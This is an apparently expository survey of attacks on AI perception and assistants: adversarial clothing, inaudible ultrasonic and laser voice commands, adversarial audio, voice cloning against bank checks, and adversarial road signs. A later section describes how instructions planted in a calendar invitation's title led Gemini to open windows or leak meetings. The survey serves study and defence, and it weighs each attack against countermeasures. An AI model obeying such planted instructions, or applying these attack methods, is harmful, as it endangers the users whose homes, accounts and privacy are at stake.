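A wanted person also has simpler options than a computed pattern. Anyone who reads the signs near the cameras in time can take another street, which works against every algorithm. A scarf and a low cap hide much of the information the matcher needs, whereas computed face paint did little against the larger networks. But an officer may notice someone who turns back at the sign or covers their face on a warm day.

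The same objection applies to patterned clothing. *Face De-Identification* argues that whether someone can use a worn pattern depends on whether it is legal, looks suspicious or draws other people's attention, regardless of its success rate. An officer who would ignore a man in a grey coat may remember one in a shirt of clashing coloured blotches. The objection is weaker where nobody is watching the video feed, or in a crowd where bright prints are common.

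Designers have tried to make adversarial clothes that look normal. Zhou and colleagues altered photographs of garments on sale so that the resulting pattern would still pass as fashion. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating layer, which reveals a pattern within 50 seconds and also changes what a thermal camera sees. The team reports success rates above 80% in places such as a street and a shopping mall. That figure needs some caution because physical tests usually give lower rates than digital ones, and the visible pattern succeeded in only 38% to 54% of cases in the team's digital tests on one standard collection of ordinary photographs. The team chose its ten best patterns for the physical test, which may partly explain the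 higher rate.

### Protesters and fugitives

Long and colleagues present their shirt as a way to protect privacy, arguing that companies often train surveillance systems on faces and movements collected without explicit consent, and that few countries regulate these systems well. Attending a lawful demonstration can reveal a protester's politics, religion or union membership, and people who expect to be identified may stay at home. Even where the police promise to delete the data of anyone who doesn't match a watchlist, protesters have to trust that this happens and that the list contains only people who should be on it.

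Evading cameras can also cause harm. Police use them to look for people wanted by the courts, including some accused of violence, whose victims have an interest in their arrest. Thys and colleagues warned that an intruder could use a printed board to get past a security camera. Armed forces may also be interested in evasion, since several of the researchers who developed the heated T-shirt are employed at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

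Fugitives and protesters need different things from a disguise. A fugitive may only have to pass one live camera once. A protester who is not on a watchlist would not set off an alert, and has more to fear from a search of recorded images weeks later. To avoid being identified this way, she would have to hide her face from every police camera and every bystander's phone for the whole march. Clothing that fools a person detector would not help her, because an investigator can find her face in the footage by looking through it.

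## Commands that a microphone hears and people do not

A microphone can pick up signals that people in the same room do not notice, and an attacker can exploit this in two ways. The first is to send a clearly spoken command to the microphone by ultrasound or laser light, which people cannot hear. The speech recogniser transcribes the command correctly, so the weakness is in the microphone. The second is to play an audible sound, such as a song, that seems harmless to listeners but that the recognition network transcribes as a command.

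### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People hear sounds from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Voice assistants filter out anything higher, but the filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, which slightly distort the signal first. If s is the incoming sound, a simple model of what reaches the filter is:

output = A × s + B × s²

In an ideal microphone B would be zero. In a real one it is small, but large enough to exploit. The attacker takes a recorded command, m, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, much as AM radio varies a radio wave:

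s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

Here f is the tone's frequency and t is time. If f is high enough, the whole signal lies above the range of human hearing. Squaring it gives:

s² = (1 + m)² × [½ + ½cos(4πft)]

The filter removes everything that is still ultrasonic, including the A × s term. What remains is:

B × (½ + m + m²/2)

The constant carries no sound, and m is the original command, now an ordinary speech signal inside the device. The last term is distortion, which peaks at a tenth of the command's strength if m peaks at 0.2 and at half if m peaks at 1. A stronger variation therefore makes the command louder but also more distorted.

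The squared term also explains why these attacks have a short range. Doubling the distance roughly halves the pressure of the ultrasound, which cuts the recovered command to about a quarter of its strength. The air also absorbs some of the ultrasound, weakening the command further.

### Ultrasound through air and tables

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested the effect on 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car. They mainly used a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic speaker that produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres. They measured separately how far away they could wake a device and command one that was already awake. A complete attack has to do both, so its range is the shorter of the two distances. That range was 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo, 110 for an iPhone 4s and 12 for an iPhone 7 Plus. An Audi's navigation system,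 which they woke by hand, accepted commands from 10 centimetres. The iPhone 6 Plus woke at 2 centimetres but did not recognise the command that followed.

Different iPhones running Siri gave very different results, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits are the main cause. Background noise also affected recognition. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode in every attempt with office noise, in 80% with café noise and in 30% with street noise. The wake phrase, which is shorter, still worked 90% of the time with street noise.

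Song and Mittal of Princeton University reported longer distances in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). Their commands succeeded every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. More power extends the range only up to a point, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones and begin to emit an audible version of the command. Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage by dividing the signal among many speakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists a range of 7.6 metres for such an array with a 6-watt source.

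A walk-by attack needs smaller equipment. Zhang and colleagues connected a phone to an amplifier, an ultrasonic transmitter and a battery, which cost less than three dollars in total, and the attack worked from up to 27 centimetres away. They also tried the phone's own speaker on an Apple Watch 2 centimetres away. The attack worked at one inaudible frequency and failed at two others. It also worked at two lower frequencies, but these sounded like crickets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide commands in an online video, which the victim's own device would play to any assistant nearby. Their results show that one obstacle is the many phone speakers that reproduce ultrasound poorly.

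Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, attached a transmitter to the underside of a table and sent commands through the surface to a phone lying on it. Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* quotes Yan as saying the attack could let an attacker read private messages, extract passcodes or place calls. It worked on at least 15 of the 17 phone models tested. Schneier (2020), in *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves*, gives the range as 43 centimetres through a glass or wooden table. Yan and colleagues demonstrated the attack over 30 feet (about 9 metres) along a large aluminium plate. The attacker doesn't need a clear view of the phone but needs access to the table beforehand.

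### Commands carried by a laser

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that microphones respond to light, which travels much further than ultrasound. They varied a laser's brightness to match the sound wave of a spoken command, and the microphone produced the same electrical signal it would have if someone had spoken the command.

The small microphones in phones and speakers contain a thin diaphragm that moves with the air and a chip that converts this movement into a voltage. The researchers opened one to find out which part responded to light. Less than a tenth of a milliwatt of light aimed at the chip was enough to overload the microphone. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this, but light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably by making the diaphragm vibrate.

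The researchers tested laser attacks on 17 devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal. They generally counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. At 30 centimetres, the attack worked on every device, with laser powers from 0.5 to 60 milliwatts. American rules limit consumer laser pointers to 5 milliwatts. At that power, using a telephoto lens to focus the beam, the researchers controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. Phones were harder to attack. Even at 60 milliwatts, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Galaxy S9 and a Pixel 2.

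Success dropped sharply near the limit of the range. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In the corridor, the devices' microphones faced the laser. A more realistic test used a Google Home standing upright by a fourth-floor window, with its microphones on top. A 5-milliwatt beam from a bell tower 75 metres away delivered a command through the closed, double-glazed window on a windy night. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, and someone in the room might notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot. The team showed that an infrared attack works at 30 centimetres but did not test it at longer range because an invisible beam can damage eyes.

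The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let those voices unlock doors. One smart lock required a spoken PIN but did not limit wrong guesses, so a computer with a synthetic voice could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. The researchers used linked accounts to unlock a Tesla and start a Ford's engine by voice, but they could not drive either car away. Phones and tablets checked the speaker's voice only for the wake word, so the command itself could be in any voice.

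### Sounds that a recogniser transcribes differently

An attack on the recognition network needs no ultrasound or laser, because the attacker alters a sound that people can hear. Carlini and Wagner set out the basic method in 2018. It is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest added sound that changes the transcript to a chosen phrase:

minimise |d|² + c × L(x + d, t)

Here x is the original recording, d is the added sound, and t is the attacker's phrase. L is the transcription loss for that phrase, and c sets how much L matters compared with keeping d quiet.

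The loss has to allow for different speaking speeds. Many recognisers divide the audio into short slices and give every letter a probability in each slice. Over three slices, the word "no" can appear as n-n-o or n-o-o, or with a blank slice at the start, middle or end. The loss adds the probabilities of all five versions and takes the negative logarithm of the total. If each has a probability of 0.02, the total is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. Raising the total to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.1. The attacker uses gradients to adjust d, just as they would adjust the pixels of a picture, until the network outputs the whole phrase.

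A quiet addition may still be audible as a hiss, especially in pauses. Psychoacoustic masking makes it less noticeable by exploiting a limit of human hearing, which is that a loud tone hides weaker ones at nearby frequencies. Software calculates how loud an added sound can be at each frequency and moment before a listener would notice it. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, adds this to the objective:

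minimise L(x + d, t) + λ × P(d)

P measures only the part of the added sound that exceeds the hearing threshold, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises it. Suppose a loud note raises the threshold at a nearby frequency to 30 units. Adding 25 units there incurs no penalty, while adding 34 incurs a penalty for the 4 units above the threshold. The attacker can therefore hide more sound under busy music than in a quiet recording of speech.

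### From sound files to rooms

Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on files fed directly into the network. Attacking an assistant in someone's home means playing the sound aloud, which distorts it. For their CommanderSong attack, Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs, which could reach many devices through ordinary media. Devil's Whisper (2020) attacked commercial systems whose internals the attacker could not see. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists Devil's Whisper as working both on files and when played aloud, but not as transferring from one system to another, so an attacker would have to prepare it separately for each target.

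Protopopov's study shows how difficult it is to make such a sound both reliable and inaudible. He attacked Wav2Vec2, an open speech recogniser, using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone. He used expectation over transformation, averaging over more than 700 simulated rooms. Without masking, the sound took an hour to compute and never produced the exact phrase he had chosen, although more than half the words were right. With masking at λ = 0.15, it took 11.5 hours and succeeded in 40% of attempts, but listeners still heard the added sound as noise. He had aimed for a λ of 1 but stopped because the number of calculation steps grew exponentially as λ increased.

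That success rate comes from only ten playbacks of one recording, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Masking restricts the added sound, so it is surprising that it made the attack more reliable. The masked version may have done better because it went through many more rounds of optimisation, but the experiment did not test the effects of masking and extra optimisation separately. Simulating rooms clearly mattered, because without it the recogniser got at least 86% of the words wrong.

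An attacker can avoid having to hide noise by making the sound from scratch. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, used a diffusion model to compose music that listeners hear only as music but translation software translates as an insult, such as "Shame on you." The researchers had the weights of the two systems they attacked, Seamless and Canary. They played the music from a consumer loudspeaker 50 centimetres from a microphone or phone in a small room. About 56% of trials succeeded overall, ranging from 25 to 47 out of 60 depending on the system, the recording device and the target language. Each set of 60 trials used only six pieces of music. A translation counted as a success if its meaning was close enough to the target, which is easier to achieve than an exact command.

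Liu and colleagues also added noise to speech files and found that noise optimised for some languages could alter translations into others. When they optimised it for English alone, the intended insult appeared in 14 of 60 Italian translations and 22 of 60 Spanish ones. Optimising for English, Mandarin, German and French raised those figures to 53 and 55, although the method had used neither Italian nor Spanish. This is probably because the network represents a sentence's meaning in much the same way whatever the language. One sound played at an international meeting could therefore falsify several translations at once.

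Newer recognisers built on large language models can also be fooled. Jin and colleagues designed AudioShield to protect callers from automated surveillance by altering their speech so that software mistranscribes it but people can still understand it. It caused wrong transcripts more than 75% of the time on each of four commercial services, two recognisers based on language models and one older type of network. When the altered speech was played through the air, the average was 69%. AudioShield was prepared on a surrogate model, so the result shows that it can cause errors in systems the user knows nothing about. But any wrong transcript counted as a success, not only one containing a chosen command such as "unlock the back door".

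### Matching defences to attacks

The table sets the main defences against the three ways of delivering a hidden command.

| Defence | Ultrasound | Laser | Adversarial sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone that does not respond to ultrasound | Removes the cause | No help | No help |
| Opaque cover over the microphone's chip | No help | Partial, because the diaphragm still responds | No help |
| Comparison between microphones | Can reveal the attack and its direction | Can reveal a beam that reaches only one | Little help, because the sound reaches all of them |
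| Software that looks for traces of injection or replay | Can work, but the early test was tiny | Can look for traces that the laser leaves | Can work, but also rejects genuine speech |
| Coarser audio before recognition | Little help, because the command is ordinary speech by then | Little help, for the same reason | Often breaks the attack, but can also harm genuine speech |
| Confirmation on an unlocked phone | Blocks the action | Blocks the action | Blocks the action |

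Filtering the signal after the microphone cannot stop an ultrasonic attack, because the command is already in the audible range by then. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that resists it well. They also propose a circuit that detects the ultrasonic signal before the filter, recovers the hidden command and subtracts it from the recording. For existing devices, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish recovered commands from ordinary speech. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but these were all synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would work in a home.

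A device with several microphones can detect some attacks by comparing what each microphone records. Ultrasound weakens differently from audible speech as it travels across a device, and *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to detect an attack and identify its direction. Comparing microphones could also help against a laser, since a person's voice reaches every microphone but a narrow beam may hit only one. The devices tested by Sugawara and colleagues had several microphones but still obeyed a command that reached only one. An attacker could respond with a wider beam, but this would require a more powerful laser. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) instead proposes checking the recorded signal for traces left by the laser.

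Adversarial sound reaches all the microphones normally, so a detector has to find signs of tampering or of a loudspeaker. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for speaker verification that was tested on a collection of 628,000 attack samples. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, so at one setting it missed 11.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected the same share of genuine recordings. In a household that gives 50 orders a day, a detector with that error rate would reject five or six genuine ones. The error rate might differ for hidden commands, which try to change the recognized words rather than the apparent speaker.

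A less demanding defence is to distort the audio slightly before recognition. Liu and colleagues found that storing each sound sample with only 8 bits cut the number of successful attacks with their altered speech from 52 to 12 out of 60. Lowering the sampling rate cut it to 21. These changes often blocked the attacker's sentence, but the translations still bore little resemblance to the original speech. An attacker who knew about the processing could also account for it when optimising the altered speech.

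Confirmation works against all three attacks if it uses a different channel from the command. A spoken "yes" or PIN offers less protection, because an attacker who can inject the command may be able to inject the answer too. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before requiring the user's phone, which prevented the exhaustive guessing that worked on the smart lock. A maker could require this confirmation for actions such as unlocking a door, but not for playing music or reporting the weather.

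Software updates can add attempt limits and detectors, but they cannot replace a microphone. ZJU Newsroom, the news service of Zhejiang University, where the DolphinAttack team worked, gave this as a reason to favour software detection. Sugawara and colleagues warned Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and the makers of the lock and cars before announcing their attack in November 2019. Their tests, like those of 2017, were done before any later fixes, so they cannot show which devices the makers have since patched. The laser and tabletop experiments also did not repeat the 2017 measurements through air. An old speaker may now run a newer assistant with the same microphone, and only a new test would show whether the original distances still apply.

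## Cloned voices and planted instructions in voice assistants

An attacker doesn't need to hide a command in ultrasound or laser light if the assistant will accept it anyway. A person can tell who is speaking, and whether the words are a command, by looking around the room and following the conversation. An assistant has only the sound and, in newer products, the messages and calendar entries it can read. An attacker can therefore imitate a voice the assistant accepts, or plant a command where the assistant will hear or read it.

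### A voice as a password

Like a phone's face check, speaker verification compares two embeddings, one from phrases the owner recorded at enrolment and one from the new recording. It accepts the speaker if the embeddings' similarity reaches the match threshold. Voice cloning does well on this test because a typical program uses one network to turn a few seconds of the victim's speech into an embedding, and a second to read out any text in a voice that fits it. Some developers also train the second network to increase the similarity between the embeddings of its output and the real speaker, which is what the verifier measures. A stricter threshold helps little. Suppose the owner scores 0.80 on a clear line but 0.55 with a cold on a bad line, and the clone scores 0.65. Any threshold that stops the clone would also reject the owner in the second case.

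An attacker can also add a faint disturbance to their own speech that moves its embedding towards the victim's. Wang and colleagues simulated playback and re-recording while computing the disturbance, and reported success rates of at least 33.5% after the sound travelled through the air. Cloning is usually easier because it requires only a sample of the victim's voice and a commercial service.

Two journalists tried voice cloning on their own bank accounts. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice uploaded five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and played the cloned voice to Lloyds Bank's phone service. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* says the clone worked after some adjustment and Cox could then see his balances and recent transfers. According to NewsNation's *Bank warns of voice-based AI scams*, he also had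 to give his date of birth, which other people can usually find out.

In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes a similar test for the BBC. An expert cloned her voice from a radio interview, and the clone got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. It worked when played through studio loudspeakers and again through an iPad at her kitchen table. She called from her registered number, so a thief might have needed her unlocked phone as well. Neither journalist reported moving any money, and so few calls cannot show how often a clone would succeed.

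Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud from voice ID. Both banks said that voice checks were more secure than knowledge-based checks, and that they used them alongside other protections. They may be right that voice checks are more secure, since criminals often steal passwords and security numbers. But customers can't replace a voice copied from the radio as they can a stolen number.

Other banks have added a second check. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes combining the voice with a PIN or a security question, and using software to detect synthetic speech. Bank of Ireland was still adopting voice checks in May 2024, more than a year after the Lloyds test, and said they would make calls faster and better for customers, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.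 PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it terrified him that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint.

Criminals clone voices too. In the best-documented British case, described in Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*, callers pose as researchers for a "lifestyle survey" and collect personal and financial details. The gang then uses a clone of the victim's voice to set up direct debits by telephone, which doesn't involve a bank's voice check. The evidence comes from National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, which told the consumer group Which? that the fraud appeared to target older people (Ramsey, *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments*).

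### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank that keeps its voice check can add a detector for synthetic speech. The main public test of such detectors is ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams in the latest competition. The organisers used recordings of almost 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and room, whereas earlier competitions used about 100 speakers in a studio. The evaluation set for detectors contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes made by 16 methods absent from the training data.

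Several teams did well. The organisers then asked the leading teams to run their detectors on samples from older collections and from In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake recordings of celebrities and politicians gathered online. The table gives results for the four teams that agreed. It lists each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when set so that it mistakes fake recordings for real ones at the same rate as real ones for fake.

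| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, attacks on voice checks | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Changes in speakers, microphones and processing may help explain the drop, because a detector can learn the sound of a collection along with the traces of synthesis. Unfamiliar generators alone don't explain it, since the fakes in ASVspoof 5 were already unfamiliar. The 2015 fakes, made with technology now more than a decade old, still caused two to three times as many errors as the modern ones. Training on more collections has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data, the detector still had an error rate of 12.7% across 14 test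 sets with the best combination.

Some generators are also much harder to detect than others. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but 0.5% for the generator that was easiest to detect and 7.7% for the hardest. The hardest was YourTTS, a voice-cloning program that anyone can download. It was also the hardest for the competition teams allowed to use outside training data.

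Complete systems, which both check the speaker and look for fakes, also do worse on new material. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) rates its system with an error score that combines rejected owners, accepted strangers and accepted fakes, where lower is better. The score was 0.04 on the collection the system was trained for and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) claims an error rate of only 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, but this is a developer's figure for its own product, and other detectors that did well on ASVspoof 5 later failed on other collections.

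An equal error rate also makes a detector look better than it would be in use, because researchers find the threshold after seeing the right answers, while a bank has to set it beforehand. At the threshold fixed in advance, the detector that won the competition's open category did no better than one that gives every caller the same answer. Wang and colleagues largely corrected this by rescaling the detector's scores with a simple formula, so the problem was the scale of the scores, not the detector's ability to tell fakes from real speech.

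Even a well-tuned detector would flag many genuine callers. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that roughly one call in 750 is potentially fraudulent. If all of those were clones, 75,000 calls would include 100. A detector with an error rate of 3.3% would catch about 97 of them and flag nearly 2,500 genuine customers. At 13%, it would catch 87 and flag almost 10,000. A flag can therefore justify asking the caller another question, but hardly justifies refusing service.

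### Speech that was not an order

Many household commands work in any voice, so a voice assistant relies mainly on its wake word to tell whether someone is addressing it. Assistants often respond when nobody has said the wake word. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) twice played 134 hours of television programmes to popular smart speakers. In the worst cases, a speaker woke by mistake 0.95 times an hour. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) found more than 1,000 phrases that wake an assistant by mistake, including "Unacceptable", which could wake Alexa, and "OK, cool", which could wake Google's assistant.

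A false wake-up usually only records a few seconds of talk, but further errors can follow. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, sent a recording of a couple's private conversation to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had mistaken a word for "Alexa", then mistaken later remarks for a request to send a message, a recipient's name and a confirmation. Advertisers have also triggered voice assistants on purpose. A 2017 television advertisement for Burger King ended with a question to Google's speakers, which responded by reading out an encyclopaedia entry about the company's hamburger until Google blocked the recording.

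Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) showed in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Echo would follow commands in audio it was playing itself. The attacker had to get the device to play the audio, for example by pairing with it over Bluetooth or through a malicious radio app. An Echo normally lowers its own volume after the wake word, which makes the rest of the command harder to recognise, but a flaw let the researchers keep the volume up. That doubled the recognition rate on average, and in the best configuration the Echo carried out 99% of the commands correctly. The researchers controlled appliances, made purchases and changed calendar entries. Amazon rated the problem as medium severity. The defence is fairly simple in principle, because a speaker has a copy of everything it plays and can ignore any wake word in it.

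In skill squatting, a user's genuine command opens an attacker's app. Alexa's apps, called skills, open when a user says their names, and an attacker can publish one whose name sounds like another. A customer of the American bank Capital One might, for instance, open a skill called "Capital Won". For *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) studied 11,460 recordings of single words to find the ones that Alexa consistently misheard. They then built 27 imitation skills around those words, and 25 of them opened at least once in place of the intended skill. The tests used recorded speech and the researchers' own skills, so the results can't be used to estimate how many customers a criminal could divert. Amazon can reduce the risk by refusing names that sound alike, but some honest developers may then have to choose different names.

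### An order in a calendar invitation

Unlike all these attacks, prompt injection needs no sound in the room, because assistants built on large language models also read emails and invitations. A single planted instruction can trigger several services in a row.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested planted instructions on Google's Gemini assistants for the web and for phones, and on a version of Google Assistant that used Gemini. In these products, a central model plans each task and hands parts of it to smaller programs, called agents, for services such as the calendar or home controls. The researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions to the model. The instructions had no effect until the user asked about upcoming events. The calendar agent then returned the event titles, including the planted one, to the central model.

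Google had anticipated part of this. One agent could not start another, and agents did not share their working material. But the central model still received every agent's output and could start any agent. The planted instructions were to wait until the user replied with something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then to call the home agent as though the user had requested it. In the demonstrations, the user's reply triggered the opening of a flat's connected windows or switched on its boiler or lights.

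Other invitations led an Android phone to join a video call, which streamed pictures of the user, or to open a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings. The paper covers 14 scenarios in all, but for three of them (phishing, lasting disinformation and a worm that spreads by email) it relies on other demonstrations or earlier work instead of a new test.

The attacker needed to know the victim's email address and get an invitation onto the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether invitations are added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user replies. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but not a former partner or coworker, whom Nassi and colleagues consider plausible attackers. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts and give no success rates.

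The researchers rated the danger with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. It scores how easy an attack is on six factors, such as equipment and expertise, from 0 to 3 each. By their description, the invitation attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely", which here means easy to carry out, not frequently attempted. They combined this rating with the harm an attack could do. They rated opening the windows as critical, because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the resident, and switching on the boiler as high. They state that 73% of the threats were high to critical, though their own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

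Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk with five defences in place, and no threat then rated above medium. This result could easily change, because the average likelihood score falls to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the window attack would count as high again. The new scores also rest on the untested assumption that an attacker would need months of work and a cluster of powerful processors to get past the defences.

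The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required the user's approval for more actions that involve private data, other apps or devices in the home. It also improved its removal of suspicious links and added software that filters out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the changes worked. Its statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

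These tests took place before Google began moving Gemini onto its home speakers in October 2025, so they don't cover the products now in people's homes. In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported that text in an invitation could lead Gemini to summarise a user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event, which the attacker might be able to read. Google fixed that flaw too, but the finding suggests that the underlying weakness had remained. The attack exposed information rather than operating a device, but it again began with an invitation and an ordinary question about the day's schedule.

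### What protection costs the user

The most thorough remedy would be to separate content from commands, so that an assistant never treats text in an email as an instruction. Language models cannot yet guarantee this, but the software around them can approximate it by requiring the user's approval before an assistant that has read outside material starts another service. This rule would have stopped the window attack, but it also interrupts useful requests, such as asking the assistant to read tomorrow's first appointment and set the heating to match.

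Nassi and colleagues suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside material, and asking the user only if the results differ. This takes more computing and probably makes the assistant slower. The assistant would also ask about the heating request every time, because that result should depend on the calendar. Filters inconvenience the user only when they block a genuine message, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through.

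Limiting permissions is simpler. An assistant without access to the lock cannot open the door, whatever instructions an invitation contains. But the owner loses a convenience that may have been the reason for buying the lock, and the loss is greater for someone who cannot easily reach the door. A narrower limit preserves more of the convenience. The assistant could be allowed to lock doors and close windows but not open them, or to read the calendar but not send its contents anywhere.

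Confirmation on an unlocked phone is the best safeguard for locks, windows, cameras and payments, and it also stops hidden commands. But the user has to find and unlock the phone, which defeats much of the purpose of a voice assistant. A spoken "yes" is more convenient, but the Echo in Portland registered a "yes" that nobody had said. If the assistant also asks for confirmation before it turns on a lamp or plays a song, people will soon approve requests without reading them. A countdown with a cancel button avoids this because it needs no approval, but it protects only users who are looking at the screen.

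## Misleading a car's cameras

Anyone can put a sticker, poster or lamp where a car's cameras will see it. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used such objects to mislead the neural networks that interpret road scenes. Cars on sale have been harder to fool, but how much harder depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or add a fake one.

### What the cameras supply

A self-driving car uses cameras to read road signs, traffic lights and lane markings, and to help locate other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Khan, Islam and Hasan note in *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) that cameras cost less than LiDAR or radar but work poorly in low light. A camera does not measure distance, so the software must work out where things are, for example by combining pictures from several cameras and projecting them onto a flat plan of the ground.

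A car can use LiDAR and radar to check where its camera places a pedestrian, but they are little help in reading the number on a speed limit sign or the colour of a traffic light. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They found evidence that 13 brands use cameras to recognise signs, and for 12 of those they found no mention of a map or any other source.

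In many cars on sale, sign recognition assists the driver by showing road signs on the dashboard. If an attack makes the car show the wrong sign, the driver can still check the road, but a driverless car has nobody to do this.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They arranged the stickers to look like graffiti, which most drivers ignore. When computing the pattern, they averaged over both simulated changes and photographs of real signs taken from many distances and angles.

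The researchers built the target networks themselves and knew their weights. One network recognised 17 common American signs and classified 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees off centre, and the network classified it as a speed limit of 45 every time. Stickers that spelled out words worked from only two thirds of the positions. They then filmed the sign with a phone fixed to a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away. The network classified the sign as a speed limit of 45 in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, classified a similarly altered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 87.5% of frames.

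The car only carried the camera, so this test could not show whether a vehicle would have driven past the sign. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the first network still misread the stop sign in 90% of cases, but it read the chosen speed limit in about 70%. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the team attacked detectors, which are harder to fool, and used a poster or stickers to make a detector miss a stop sign.

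### Altered speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, tested a production car whose software they could not inspect. A driver would see one speed limit on their signs, but the car was meant to detect another. They kept the changes to shades of grey so that the pattern might pass for dirt or sun damage.

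The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their sign designs to fool the car, so they selected the best ones before printing any. They used their own neural networks to design about 1,500 signs, then showed them on a television to a camera 7 to 15 metres away. About 100 signs fooled a different network from more than 90% of the viewing positions, and the researchers picked some of these by hand to print at full size. They then drove the car past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

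About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and the successful ones worked on almost every lap. These designs had been selected for printing, so an attacker who printed an unselected design should expect a much lower rate. The 40% also includes signs that made the car's sign recognition freeze for about a minute, an effect nobody had planned. The researchers took their readings from the car's internal data network, so the results show what the car recognised, not how it would have driven.

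### Four cars on a car park roof

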